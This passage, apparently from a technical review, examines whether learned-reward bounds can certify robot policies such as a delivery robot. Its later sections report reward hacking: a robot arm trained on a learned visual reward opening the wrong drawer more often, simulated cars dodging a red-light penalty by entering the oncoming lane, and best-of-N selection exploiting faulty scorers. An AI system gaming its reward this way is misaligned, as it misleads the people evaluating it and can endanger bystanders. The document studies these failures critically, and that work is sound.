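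The tighter bound depends on stronger assumptions. Syed and Schapire's result holds for any demonstrator weights, while the posterior bound focuses on weights that are plausible under the prior and the softmax model. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights from the same uniform distribution that their method used as its prior, and their demonstrator made no mistakes, so the 98% success rate was measured under conditions where the assumptions were almost exactly right.

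When the demonstrator instead acted at random a fifth of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. At c = 50, the bounds were often too low because the method treated the demonstrator's mistakes as deliberate choices. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrators. Brown and Niekum left the choice of c for a particular demonstrator to future work.

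Accuracy also depended on the policy under test. After one demonstration, every bound except the one at the 99% level became less accurate as the policy moved further from the optimal one. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for a policy that chose the wrong action in more than three quarters of the squares.

The driving test was closer to a certifier's problem. A simulated car travelled faster than the surrounding traffic on a three-lane highway and had to change lanes to avoid other cars. Brown and Niekum gave the method one collision-free demonstration of 100 steps, then used it to rank three policies. They compared the method with a worst-case bound, which assumes the reward weights that make the policy look worst.

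| Policy | Average collisions | Bound on 95% value at risk | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The posterior bound ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranked the careful policy last because that policy used the lanes differently from the demonstrator. Lane use outweighed collisions in this bound because a car is always in some lane but collides only occasionally.

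A correct ranking doesn't show that the top policy is safe, because one of the three would have come first even if all of them had hit other cars. The method also doesn't provide a pass mark. The largest possible loss is again 10, yet the policy with no collisions and the one that averaged 13.65 differ by only 0.24. A certifier who set the limit at 1.1 would have approved a car that ignores traffic, and the method gives no reason to choose 1.0 instead. The careful policy's 0.85 is not a measure of danger, because it includes uncertainty about whether the demonstrator had a lane preference.

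Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the loss easier to interpret by dividing it by the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random. A value of 0.3 means that the policy gives up 30% of that gap. Their robot keeps requesting demonstrations until the bound falls below a threshold the user has chosen. But acting at random is a very low standard for a machine among pedestrians, and a policy that closes 70% of the gap could still hit people.

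Trinh and colleagues also tried the method with 11 people, who taught a grid-world agent and a simulated car through an online interface. The method stopped after participants had demonstrated actions in only 22% to 25% of the possible situations. Of their demonstrations, 14% in the grid world and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal under the reward they were supposed to follow. In separate simulations with artificial mistakes, the rate of false declarations that the robot had learned enough stayed below 5% until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The team did not test the method on a physical robot.

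### Bayesian REX: preferences and learned features

Solving a decision problem for every sampled reward is feasible in a small grid. For an Atari video game learned from screen images, a single sample would take more than ten hours on a graphics processor. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoid this step with a method called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. It learns from comparisons between whole runs, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

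P(preferences | w) = Π exp(β w·Φ_j) / (exp(β w·Φ_i) + exp(β w·Φ_j)).

The product is over every pair in which run j ranks above run i. Φ_i lists the total of each feature over run i, so w·Φ_i is the run's return under weights w, and β plays the same role as c. The formula doesn't contain Q_R, so computing it doesn't require finding the best policy for each candidate reward.

The features come from a neural network that Brown and colleagues first train on the demonstrations, using the rankings and tasks such as predicting the next situation or the time between two frames. They then freeze everything except the last layer, which leaves 64 fixed features and 64 unknown weights. They calculate the feature totals of each run only once, and testing a new set of weights then takes a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, they sampled 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop, whereas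 the older method, at ten hours per reward, would have needed more than a century.

To bound a policy's performance, the team plays it 100 times and averages the feature totals to get Φ_π. The policy's expected return under weights w is then w·Φ_π. The 5th percentile of these returns across the sampled weights is the lower bound on return, not a bound on loss.

Brown and colleagues trained the reward on 12 demonstrations per game, ranked by the true game score, so the rankings contained no human error. They computed bounds for four partly trained policies and for a policy that does nothing.

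| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound (5th percentile) | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best of the four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest of the four | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Seaquest, best of the four | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
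| Seaquest, does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, a player that does nothing survives until the software stops the game after almost 100,000 steps. Runs that score well also tend to be long, so a learned reward function may give a small reward for each step, and the idle policy gets the highest mean return. But some of the sampled reward functions penalise idleness, and over 100,000 steps the penalties add up to a very large negative total. The bound therefore correctly marks the policy as risky despite its high mean.

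The bound failed badly in Seaquest, where the idle policy's lower bound was more than 30 times that of the best trained player. The idle policy's bound was lower per step, at 0.008 against 0.011, but its run was 44 times as long. In Breakout, the idle policy also had a higher bound than a policy that played the game, and a policy that scored 401 had the worst bound. Brown and colleagues suggest that this was because no demonstration had scored above 32, so the rankings contained little evidence about such good play.

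Adding comparisons corrected both errors. In Seaquest, adding one idle run at the bottom of the ranking reduced the idle policy's bound to −578.2. In Breakout, the team added one idle run and one run of the high-scoring policy, and the bounds became −13.5 and 289.1, respectively. But the team knew from the true scores which policies the method had misjudged. A certifier who relies on the bound to identify such policies would not know which comparison to add.

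An earlier version of the method shows how much the bound depends on the features. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) used a differently trained network and let the idle Breakout policy run for much longer. The idle policy's bound was −134.9, well below that of the weakest trained player. The posterior describes uncertainty about the weights of the frozen features, but not about whether the network learned the right features. Brown and Niekum also note that the scale of the true reward is unknown, so the bounds are most useful for comparing policies.

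Even comparisons between policies can be wrong when one of them was trained on the learned reward. In Beam Rider runs cut to 2,000 steps, a policy trained on the learned reward had a lower bound of 38.1 and a true score of 649, while a policy trained on the real score had a lower bound of 19.5 and a true score of 2,135. Brown and colleagues write that their bounds are safe only with respect to their assumptions: good features, a random walk that explores the possible weights quickly enough, and accurate preferences.

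### Adding uncertainty about what the policy does

All these calculations need the policy's expected feature totals. Brown and Niekum got them from a model or simulator of the task. Bayesian REX estimates them from 100 runs, but its bound doesn't account for the sampling error. If the maker of the delivery robot doesn't want to run the new policy near people, it could treat each feature as a reward and estimate its total with the methods for logged data.

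Suppose that these methods give an estimate Φ̂_i for each feature, and that with 95% confidence every true total Φ_i is within ε_i of its estimate. For any weights w,

w·Φ = w·Φ̂ + Σ w_i(Φ_i − Φ̂_i) ≥ w·Φ̂ − Σ|w_i|ε_i.

Uncertainty in the feature estimates lowers the return bound by Σ|w_i|ε_i, where w_i is the reward weight on feature i and ε_i is the margin of error in its estimate. For example, suppose the robot's features are progress, estimated at 0.90 ± 0.02, and intrusion on pedestrians' space, estimated at 0.10 ± 0.05. With weights of 0.3 and −0.7, the estimated return is 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20. The deduction is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.041, which leaves a lower limit of 0.159. The analyst calculates this lower limit for every sampled reward, then takes the 5th percentile.

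If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, the deduction is never more than the largest ε_i. Bayesian REX instead makes the squares of the weights sum to 1. With 64 features and the same error ε in each, the deduction could then reach 8ε. The individual errors also grow with the number of features, because all 64 intervals have to hold at once. One simple way to ensure this is to give each interval an error level of 5%/64, or about 0.08%.

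Features that people dislike cause a further problem, because the deduction relies on an upper limit for intrusions. Logs cannot supply that limit if the new policy does things the old one never did, so the maker would need a lower bound on the number of steps without an intrusion. Bounding the loss is harder, because the analyst must find the best policy for every sampled reward, which requires a model of the street. Comparing the new policy with the current one requires only the feature totals of both.

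The result mixes two kinds of probability, because the 95% for the feature totals is a confidence level and the 5th percentile comes from a posterior. Strictly, it means that in at least 95% of repeated log collections, the return has at least a 95% posterior probability of exceeding the limit. The maker can add the two error levels and report 10% only if it averages over imagined cases in which people's rewards vary as the prior describes. For the actual people's reward, the method could fail more than 10% of the time.

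### Methods that use one kind of probability throughout

Using confidence levels for both the reward and the world avoids the mixture. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) does this with only records of people's actions. It keeps the softmax model and fixes its scale so that c = 1. The logarithm of the probability that people choose an action can then be used in place of the unknown reward. If operators yield 90% of the time, yielding scores log 0.9 = −0.11 and going first scores log 0.1 = −2.30.

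This substitute differs from the true reward only by terms that cancel from one step to the next. The remainder depends on the starting situation, which is the same for every policy, so the substitute gives the correct difference between two policies' expected returns even though each return is wrong. With a single decision, a policy that yields half the time falls short of the operators by 0.4 × 2.20 = 0.88. The true returns stay unknown unless the analyst adds an assumption, such as a fixed reward for one reference action.

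The team's confidence intervals account for errors in the estimated choice probabilities and the estimated behaviour of the world. In simulations with 2,500 to 10,000 logged runs, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 90% to 97% of 300 repetitions. The guarantee is a large-sample approximation and requires people to choose every action with at least some minimum probability in every situation. Operators who never steer at a pedestrian would violate that condition. The comparison also applies only while the world responds as it did in the logs. The team's real data concerned doctor visits and contraceptive choices, so the method has not yet been tested on robots.

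*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a confidence radius for a candidate policy's value in a new task. The radius is the error in the fitted model of people's choices, multiplied by a factor that describes how strongly this error affects the policy and by a constant that grows with the square of the number of actions. With four actions and the other main parameter of the choice model set to 1, the constant is about 34,500, so a small radius may require an enormous amount of data.

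Other researchers train policies using uncertainty about both the reward and the world. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) uses a posterior for both, and samples possible rewards and possible worlds together. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) pairs a confidence set for the reward with a deliberately pessimistic model of the world. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner explores where it is most uncertain about preferences and the world, within a set of policies that earlier data supports. The guarantees in these papers apply to the learning algorithm, but a maker seeking certification needs a bound on the particular policy it submits.

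*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tests a particular candidate policy. Its algorithm splits the data the way Thomas and colleagues' policy improvement method does, but its test uses an upper bound on unsafe behaviour. The user must supply the measure of unsafe behaviour, so the guarantee is only as relevant as that measure.

### Bounds on physical robots

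Brown, Niekum, Trinh and their colleagues tested posterior bounds only in simulators and games. Recent bounds for physical robots use simpler evidence. They score what the robot visibly achieved, so they do not need an inferred reward. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses a small number of real runs to compute lower bounds on performance for robots that learned to handle objects from demonstrations. The bounds cover the whole distribution of performance as well as the average, so they can describe poor runs.

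*Physical AI* reports a robot that succeeded in 38 of 50 trials (76%), with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 64.1%. Distinguishing a robot with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 independent trials of each. The maker of the delivery robot could train with a learned reward and still evaluate the finished policy this way, by counting how often it yields. Someone would have to define a failure to yield precisely enough to count it, and the robot would have to make the runs among real pedestrians.

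## Does a high score under a learned reward mean the machine is safe?

Counting how often the robot yields doesn't involve the learned reward. A maker that instead submits a bound on learned return has to show that a robot with a high return rarely hurts anyone. A correct bound may not show this, partly because it concerns average return and partly because the learned reward can differ from what people want.

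### From an average score to a collision rate

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a collision costs at least c, so a run with a collision scores at most 1 − c. (This c has nothing to do with the confidence parameter in the softmax formula.) If a share q of runs includes a collision, the expected return J satisfies

J ≤ q(1 − c) + (1 − q) = 1 − cq.

A lower bound ρ on expected return therefore limits the collision rate to

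q ≤ (1 − ρ) / c.

With ρ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, the upper bound on collisions is 2% of trips. A fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day could have 40 collisions a day and still be within that bound. To lower the bound to one collision in 500,000 trips with the same c, the maker would need ρ = 0.999999.

Even a robot that never hits anyone is unlikely to score that high, because the formula treats every lost point as a possible collision. If delays and jerky steering reduce a collision-free robot's average return to 0.97, no amount of data can bring the limit below 6%. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a related problem in driving, where developers often combine safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance into one number, and offline scores then diverge from safety on the road.

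When the reward is learned, c is uncertain too. People's choices contain little information about c if few of the clips they compared show a collision. Suppose there is a 5% posterior probability that c is below 0.02. Even if ρ stays at 0.99, the maker can then claim with 95% probability only that at most half of all trips involve a collision.

A reward function can penalise crashes very lightly. Knox and colleagues examined nine hand-written driving rewards, and even the strictest scored driving above staying parked until the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk teenage drivers.

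The maker could set the cost of a collision instead of learning it. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a delivery is worth at most $5 to everyone it affects. If the maker shows that the average trip is worth at least zero, counting each death as a loss of $11.6 million, then at most about one trip in 2.3 million can be fatal.

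That limit is far stricter because a death now takes up almost the whole scale. The average also becomes much harder to estimate, since a few very rare runs dominate it. Heavy penalties can also disrupt training, because a policy that still crashes often may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

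### Harms that the reward leaves out

Suppose the delivery robot's learned reward has only two features, progress and intrusion on pedestrians' space:

reward = (1 − u) × progress − u × intrusion,

where u is the unknown weight on intrusion. A new policy averages 0.95 for progress and 0.05 for intrusion, so its return is 0.95 − u. Two versions of the robot have exactly these averages. But on a tenth of its trips, one of them waits to cross the road on the ramp that wheelchair users need to get onto the pavement.

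Suppose the posterior for u is centred on 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05 after 100 comparisons and 0.005 after 10,000. The 5th percentile of the return rises from 0.17 to 0.24 for both versions. The posterior cannot reveal the blocked ramp because none of the candidate rewards depends on ramps.

Showing raters the blocked ramp doesn't change the posterior either. If two runs have the same progress and intrusion, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts an even split for every value of u, so the raters' answers provide no evidence about u. The answers can still reveal the omission. If 19 out of 20 raters prefer the run that leaves the ramp clear, the prediction of an even split is almost certainly wrong, because a result that lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 25,000 tries.

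A certifier can look for missing features by comparing the model's predictions with the answers of raters whose choices were not used to learn the reward. But someone has to think of including a clip of a robot blocking a ramp, and the raters have to notice that the ramp is blocked. In a clip of one or two seconds, the robot may look as if it is just waiting.

Richer features also help by lowering the bound when relevant comparisons are missing. If the reward had a ramp feature but none of the compared runs blocked a ramp, the posterior for that feature's weight would stay about as wide as the prior. The lower bound for the ramp-blocking robot would then fall, giving the maker a reason to collect the missing comparisons. Brown and colleagues trained their 64 features partly to reconstruct the game screen, which encourages the network to retain whatever is visible. But 64 numbers cannot encode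 everything, and a network trained only on demonstrations may have no feature for a harm that never occurs in them.

An omission matters less if another feature covers most of the same harm. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their hand-written reward penalised collisions and running red lights but not driving past stop signs, because the map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. They then watched 117 stop-sign violations from tests on a standard driving benchmark. In 62% of these the car had nobody to yield to, and in another 24% it yielded but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

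With a collision penalty, the cars learned to yield in most cases where yielding mattered. The delivery robot would not learn to keep off the ramp this way, because a stationary robot can block a wheelchair user without touching anyone.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

An operator who always yields shows that yielding is better than going first, but not how much better. A perfect operator would behave the same way whether the penalty for going first was 0.01 or 0.9. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that even unlimited demonstrations from a perfect demonstrator identify only the best policies and, except in trivial cases, don't determine how the others rank. A certifier needs that ranking because the policy a maker submits is unlikely to be perfect.

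The softmax model avoids this problem by using people's mistakes, on the assumption that people make a mistake less often when it loses more reward. Skalse and Abate prove that unlimited data determine the ranking of all policies if people follow the model exactly. The ranking is correct even if the analyst assumes the wrong confidence parameter, because that error only multiplies every reward by the same factor. Brown and Niekum's bounds still failed with that parameter set to 50, but their demonstrator sometimes acted completely at random, which doesn't fit the softmax model at any setting.

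The guarantee no longer holds if the world responds differently to the robot's actions. Suppose that when the robot slows down, a pedestrian is equally likely to step back or keep walking. If the reward is +1,000 when she steps back and −1,000 when she keeps walking, it averages zero, so operators with that reward would behave exactly like operators without it. If pedestrians in another town step back 50.1% of the time, the same reward averages +2 each time the robot slows down, which could outweigh the rewards for everything else the robot does.

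Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the change is. Two rewards that fit the same behaviour in one place can rank policies in nearly opposite orders in the other. The analyst could use a prior that rules out large hidden terms such as the ±1,000, but the protection would then come from the prior, not the data.

Similar problems arise if the analyst's model of people is slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models as misspecified in most applications. These models assume, for example, that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, although behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate, or in how the world is assumed to respond to actions, can make the learned reward badly wrong.

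These worst-case results, which assume unlimited data, show that a small error in the model does not guarantee a small error in the reward. They don't show how large the reward error usually is. Another result, about small deviations in the observed behaviour, assumes demonstrators who are almost indifferent between all policies, which Skalse and Abate consider unlikely.

Skalse and Abate do not calculate how often a stated 95% bound would hold under a wrong model, but the two-feature robot gives a rough idea. Suppose people's real weight on intrusion is 0.75, while the wrong model leads the analyst towards 0.70. The robot's real return is then 0.20, not 0.25. If the errors are bell-shaped and shrink as in the earlier example, the lower bound is correct in the following share of repeated data collections.

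| Comparisons | How often the "95%" lower bound is correct |
|---|---|
| 25 | 87% |
| 100 | 74% |
| 400 | 36% |
| 1,600 | 1% |
| 10,000 | practically never |

More data make the bound less reliable because the posterior narrows around the wrong value. If the model had erred in the other direction, the bound would hold almost every time. The stated 95% is therefore a poor guide to how often the bound holds unless someone has tested the model of people separately.

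Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors in the learned reward, and more accurate models reduced them. Researchers can also learn the model of people from the same data as the reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this always leaves degenerate explanations. For example, an operator who yields may want to yield, or he may want to go first but always do the opposite of what he wants. How researchers ask for preferences also matters. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) have people compare whole runs instead of short segments, to reduce errors in the assumed model of their choices.

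### Training on the measure that certifies

Errors in a learned reward matter more when a developer uses the reward to choose a policy. Suppose 100 candidate policies all have a true return of 0.80, and the learned reward misjudges each one by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the candidate with the highest learned return will score about 0.93. With 10,000 candidates, the top candidate will score about 0.99, although its true return is still 0.80.

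Testing the winning policy on fresh logs doesn't correct this. It removes the effect of lucky runs, but the same reward will give the same behaviour the wrong score again. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. A reward may fit the recorded preferences well and still fail as a training target.

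In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that judges from camera images whether a robot has done its task. The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose from 14% to 25%. When the team used the simulator's own record of success as the reward, the success rate rose by about 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by less than 2. In trials on a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before Robometer training to 24.2% after.

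Two common checks, the success rate and Robometer's overall accuracy, missed the problem. The success rate had risen. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time, but it scored a success above a wrong-drawer run only about 54% of the time. In most failures the robot achieved very little, so the 85% mainly reflected Robometer's ability to recognise such runs.

Training makes a type of run more common if it scores above the policy's average. Before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all runs. When training includes a penalty for departing from the original policy, the ideal result multiplies each run's probability by exp(k × score), where k increases with the strength of training, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If every run had the average score of its type, k = 2 would raise successes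 from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, roughly what Luo and colleagues measured. In their experiment, the average Robometer score rose by 0.137, so a valid lower bound on that average could also have risen while the robot opened the wrong drawer more often.

Other recent robot rewards show similar errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward that a vision-language model gave a robot for assembling a nut increased during training, but the robot never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot opened a drawer as intended.

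Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations. Their simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the car's own lane. In 16% of the violations, the car avoided the line by driving into the oncoming lane. The other 84% occurred because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training simulator. The team could trace the loophole to how it had drawn the stop lines, but a reward learned by a neural network has no written rule to inspect.

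A robot can also exploit a faulty score without further training if it generates several possible movements and carries out the highest-scoring one. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this in simulation with a scorer to which they had added errors. In one analysis, they rejected every movement that the scorer predicted would be unsafe. The robot still made 95 unsafe choices with 5 options per decision and 161 with 75, none of which a filter based on the same scorer's predictions could have caught.

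Across all 60 tasks, using the faulty scorer to choose among 75 options still reduced the share of runs with a safety violation slightly, from 10.3% to 9.1%. An accurate scorer reduced it to 4.5%. The faulty scorer was a simulator, not a learned reward. For learned rewards, Khattar and colleagues cite Bakshi and Bose (2026), who found that planning with a reward learned from preferences could reduce the true return by up to 76%.

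A maker could train on one learned reward and certify with another, but this helps only if the two have different errors. Luo and colleagues also trained policies on a second visual reward model, RoboReward-8B. The Robometer scores of those policies rose by 0.057, compared with 0.062 for policies trained on true success. But wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points for the RoboReward-8B policies, compared with 1.6 points for the policies trained on true success. A certifier who used Robometer as the independent measure would have seen almost no difference between the two sets of policies.

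People watching the runs can see which drawer the robot opened. Luo and colleagues propose labelling 120 to 512 runs of the original policy before training, then checking whether wrong-object runs score higher than the runs they would replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The method works only for failures someone has already named, so it would not find the blocked ramp unless the labels included it.

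A system that chooses which questions people answer can search for errors more directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train a policy on the current reward, then ask for comparisons between its runs and those of a safe reference policy. They use the answers to correct the reward, mainly by lowering it where the policy earned too much, and repeat. On standard tests of reward hacking, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But they generated the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, so their tests had no error in the model of how people answer. Each retrained policy may also exploit a new error in the reward, so the maker still has to show people runs of the final policy.

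Knox and colleagues saw no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing what people want. Having held-out raters watch the finished policy comes closest to doing so, because they judge the behaviour itself. But they can judge only the runs they see, and a robot that injures someone once in 500,000 trips will almost certainly look safe in a few hundred videos.

### Whose preferences the reward records

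Human ratings also depend on who the raters are. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, residents and nearby pedestrians among those with a stake in how an automated vehicle drives. They expect the right balance between these interests to differ between regions, and even for the same car in different contexts. But pedestrians rarely supply the rankings or demonstrations. The delivery robot's demonstrations come from remote operators whose job is to deliver groceries, and its rankings would probably come from paid annotators.

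Suppose raters compare two runs, one where the robot slips through a gap ahead of a wheelchair user and a slower one where it waits. Among remote operators, 80% prefer the faster run, while 95% of wheelchair users prefer the robot to wait. If 95 out of 100 raters are operators and the rest are wheelchair users, about 76% of the answers favour the faster run, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward about 1.2 points higher. With equal numbers of operators and wheelchair users, waiting gets a reward about 0.3 points higher. In both cases the posterior narrows as answers accumulate, even though the two rewards would train the robot to do opposite things.

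A maker could recruit pedestrians as raters, including wheelchair users and people with poor sight. It would still have to decide how much each group's answers should count, and collecting more comparisons would not settle that.

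## Which assumptions behind the bounds fail once the machine is deployed?

Even if the maker finds a reward that both operators and pedestrians accept, or counts failures to yield instead of using a learned reward, its bound still depends on assumptions about the trips that supplied the data. Most of these assumptions fail to some degree on real streets.

### Trips on the same day resemble each other

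The standard formulas assume that trips are independent, but on an icy day every robot in the fleet may slip, and a street festival puts them all in the same crowd. If the outcomes of two trips on the same day have correlation r, and each day has m trips, the variance of the measured failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent trips. For 10,000 trips over 100 days with r = 0.05, that factor is 5.95, so the trips provide about as much information as 1,680 independent ones.

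If none of the 10,000 trips failed, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.03%, but with only 1,680 independent trips it would be about 0.18%. Collecting data on more days would lower this limit, but adding robots would hardly help, because with 100 days and a within-day correlation of 0.05, the effective number of trips stays below 100/0.05 = 2,000 however many the fleet makes.

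The maker also has to know r, and a log without failures contains no information about it. A safer method treats each day as a single observation, the share of that day's trips that failed. A hundred clean days then give an upper bound of 2.95% on the failure rate, almost a hundred times the original figure. Even this method assumes that the days are independent, and a two-week cold spell would violate that assumption.

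### The streets change

The intervals in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* hold only if testers draw each environment, including its lighting and objects, from the same distribution the robot will encounter in deployment. Testing a delivery robot from April to September does not meet that condition for winter.

One correction uses the total-variation distance ε, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. For returns between 0 and 1, the expected return can fall by at most ε, so subtracting ε from a valid lower bound keeps it valid. With ε = 0.05, a lower bound of 0.97 becomes 0.92. The correction is far too coarse for rare failures, because the same ε raises an upper limit on the failure probability from 0.03% to 5.03%.

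A much smaller shift can still be dangerous. Suppose the robot fails on 5% of trips past roadworks, and 0.1% of the trips in the data passed any. Roadworks then cause failures on 0.005% of all trips. If the share of trips passing roadworks rises to 1%, these failures occur on 0.05% of all trips, which alone exceeds the old limit of 0.03%. The total-variation distance between the two mixes of trips is only 0.009, but adding it to the limit would raise the limit by 0.9 percentage points, about 20 times the real increase in the failure rate.

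A maker that knows how the mix of trips will change can bound the failure rate for each kind of trip, then average the bounds, weighted by each kind's new share of trips. But only about 10 of its 10,000 trips passed roadworks, and 10 trips without a failure can only bound the failure rate at 26%. To get a tighter bound, the maker would have to send the robot past many more roadworks.

Reweighting is another option, but the usual weights correct only for the change of policy. For example, the conformal intervals of Foffano and colleagues assume that runs start in the same mix of situations and that the world responds in the same way. To adjust for a new city, the maker would also need the ratio of each situation's probability there to its probability in the original city, which it can't estimate without data from the new city.

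Robust methods instead compute the worst result within a chosen range of changes. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let the probability of each possible next situation rise or fall by up to a factor Λ. The worst-case value of what comes next is then

(1/Λ) × (average value) + (1 − 1/Λ) × (average over the worst 1/(Λ + 1) of outcomes).

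Suppose an action leads to a collision, worth 0, 1% of the time and to a safe result, worth 1, otherwise. Λ = 2 reduces the action's value from 0.99 to 0.98, as if collisions were twice as likely. The method applies this penalty at every step. A collision risk of 0.01% per step adds up to 3.0% over 300 steps, and Λ = 2 raises that to 5.8%.

The worst case is also harder to estimate. In a simple simulated task with 20,000 logged transitions, the typical error of the team's best estimator was about 0.002 with no shift and 0.057 with Λ = 2. The analyst must choose Λ by judgement, because data from the old streets cannot show how much the new ones differ. No value of Λ covers an event that had zero probability under the old conditions, such as meeting a tram when the old town had none. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) limits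 the bias from changed conditions for single-step decisions but leaves sequences of decisions to future work.

### People adapt to the robot

Importance weighting accounts for pedestrians' reactions to the robot during a run, because the logs record them, but not for what people learn about a new policy over weeks. If people discover that the new robot always yields, more of them may step out in front of it, and the old robot's logs contain little of that behaviour.

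In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot among 20 pedestrians in a 12-metre square to measure how much a policy can depend on people's cooperation. A policy trained among pedestrians who made way for the robot succeeded in 99.2% of runs among similar pedestrians. If the 1,250 test runs were independent runs of one policy, they would support a 95% lower limit of about 98.6% on its success rate. But the policy's success rate averaged only about 81% across five types of crowd, including one in which nobody made way, and about 77% across the four types it had not trained with.

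The team's remedy estimates which nearby people are reacting to the robot and adjusts the robot's caution to match. This raised average success to 96%, with paths about 17% shorter than those of a policy that always assumed no cooperation. However, the estimates were wrong about 15% of the time, and the robot still collided in 4.5% of runs in crowds that ignored it. The success rates were measured in simulation, and the method provides no bound for a sixth type of crowd.

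*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) shows how to carry a guarantee from one policy to the next. The method starts with a predicted path for a pedestrian and uses recorded paths to find a radius around it that contains the real path with, say, 95% probability. A car that stays outside that radius is safe with the same probability, but only while it keeps the policy under which the paths were recorded, because pedestrians will move differently if it starts to accelerate harder.

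To cover a policy update, the team assumes that changing the car's commands by a given amount shifts the pedestrian's path by at most β times that amount, and enlarges the radius by that maximum shift. If β is 2 metres per m/s² and the update changes acceleration by at most 0.1 m/s², the radius grows by 0.2 metres. The car then drives with the new policy, and the team measures the radius again.

If each step can amplify a difference by 10%, an early difference can grow 117-fold over 50 steps, and β grows with it. The formula also requires at least 600 recorded runs under each new policy to guarantee 95% safety with 95% confidence. In some cases β may not exist, because a tiny change in the car's speed can determine whether a pedestrian stops or crosses, and her path then differs by metres.

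Estimated safety margins can miss their target even without a deliberate shift in conditions. The robot in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) fell slightly short of its specified 99% safety level because the neural network that set its margin during each run made errors. According to the paper, performance will likely suffer further if conditions change.

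### The logs omit what the driver noticed

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* that human drivers hear horns and screeching tyres, while many self-driving systems record only camera images and laser distance measurements. Such a hidden cause biases an off-policy estimate if it affects both the driver's action and the result.

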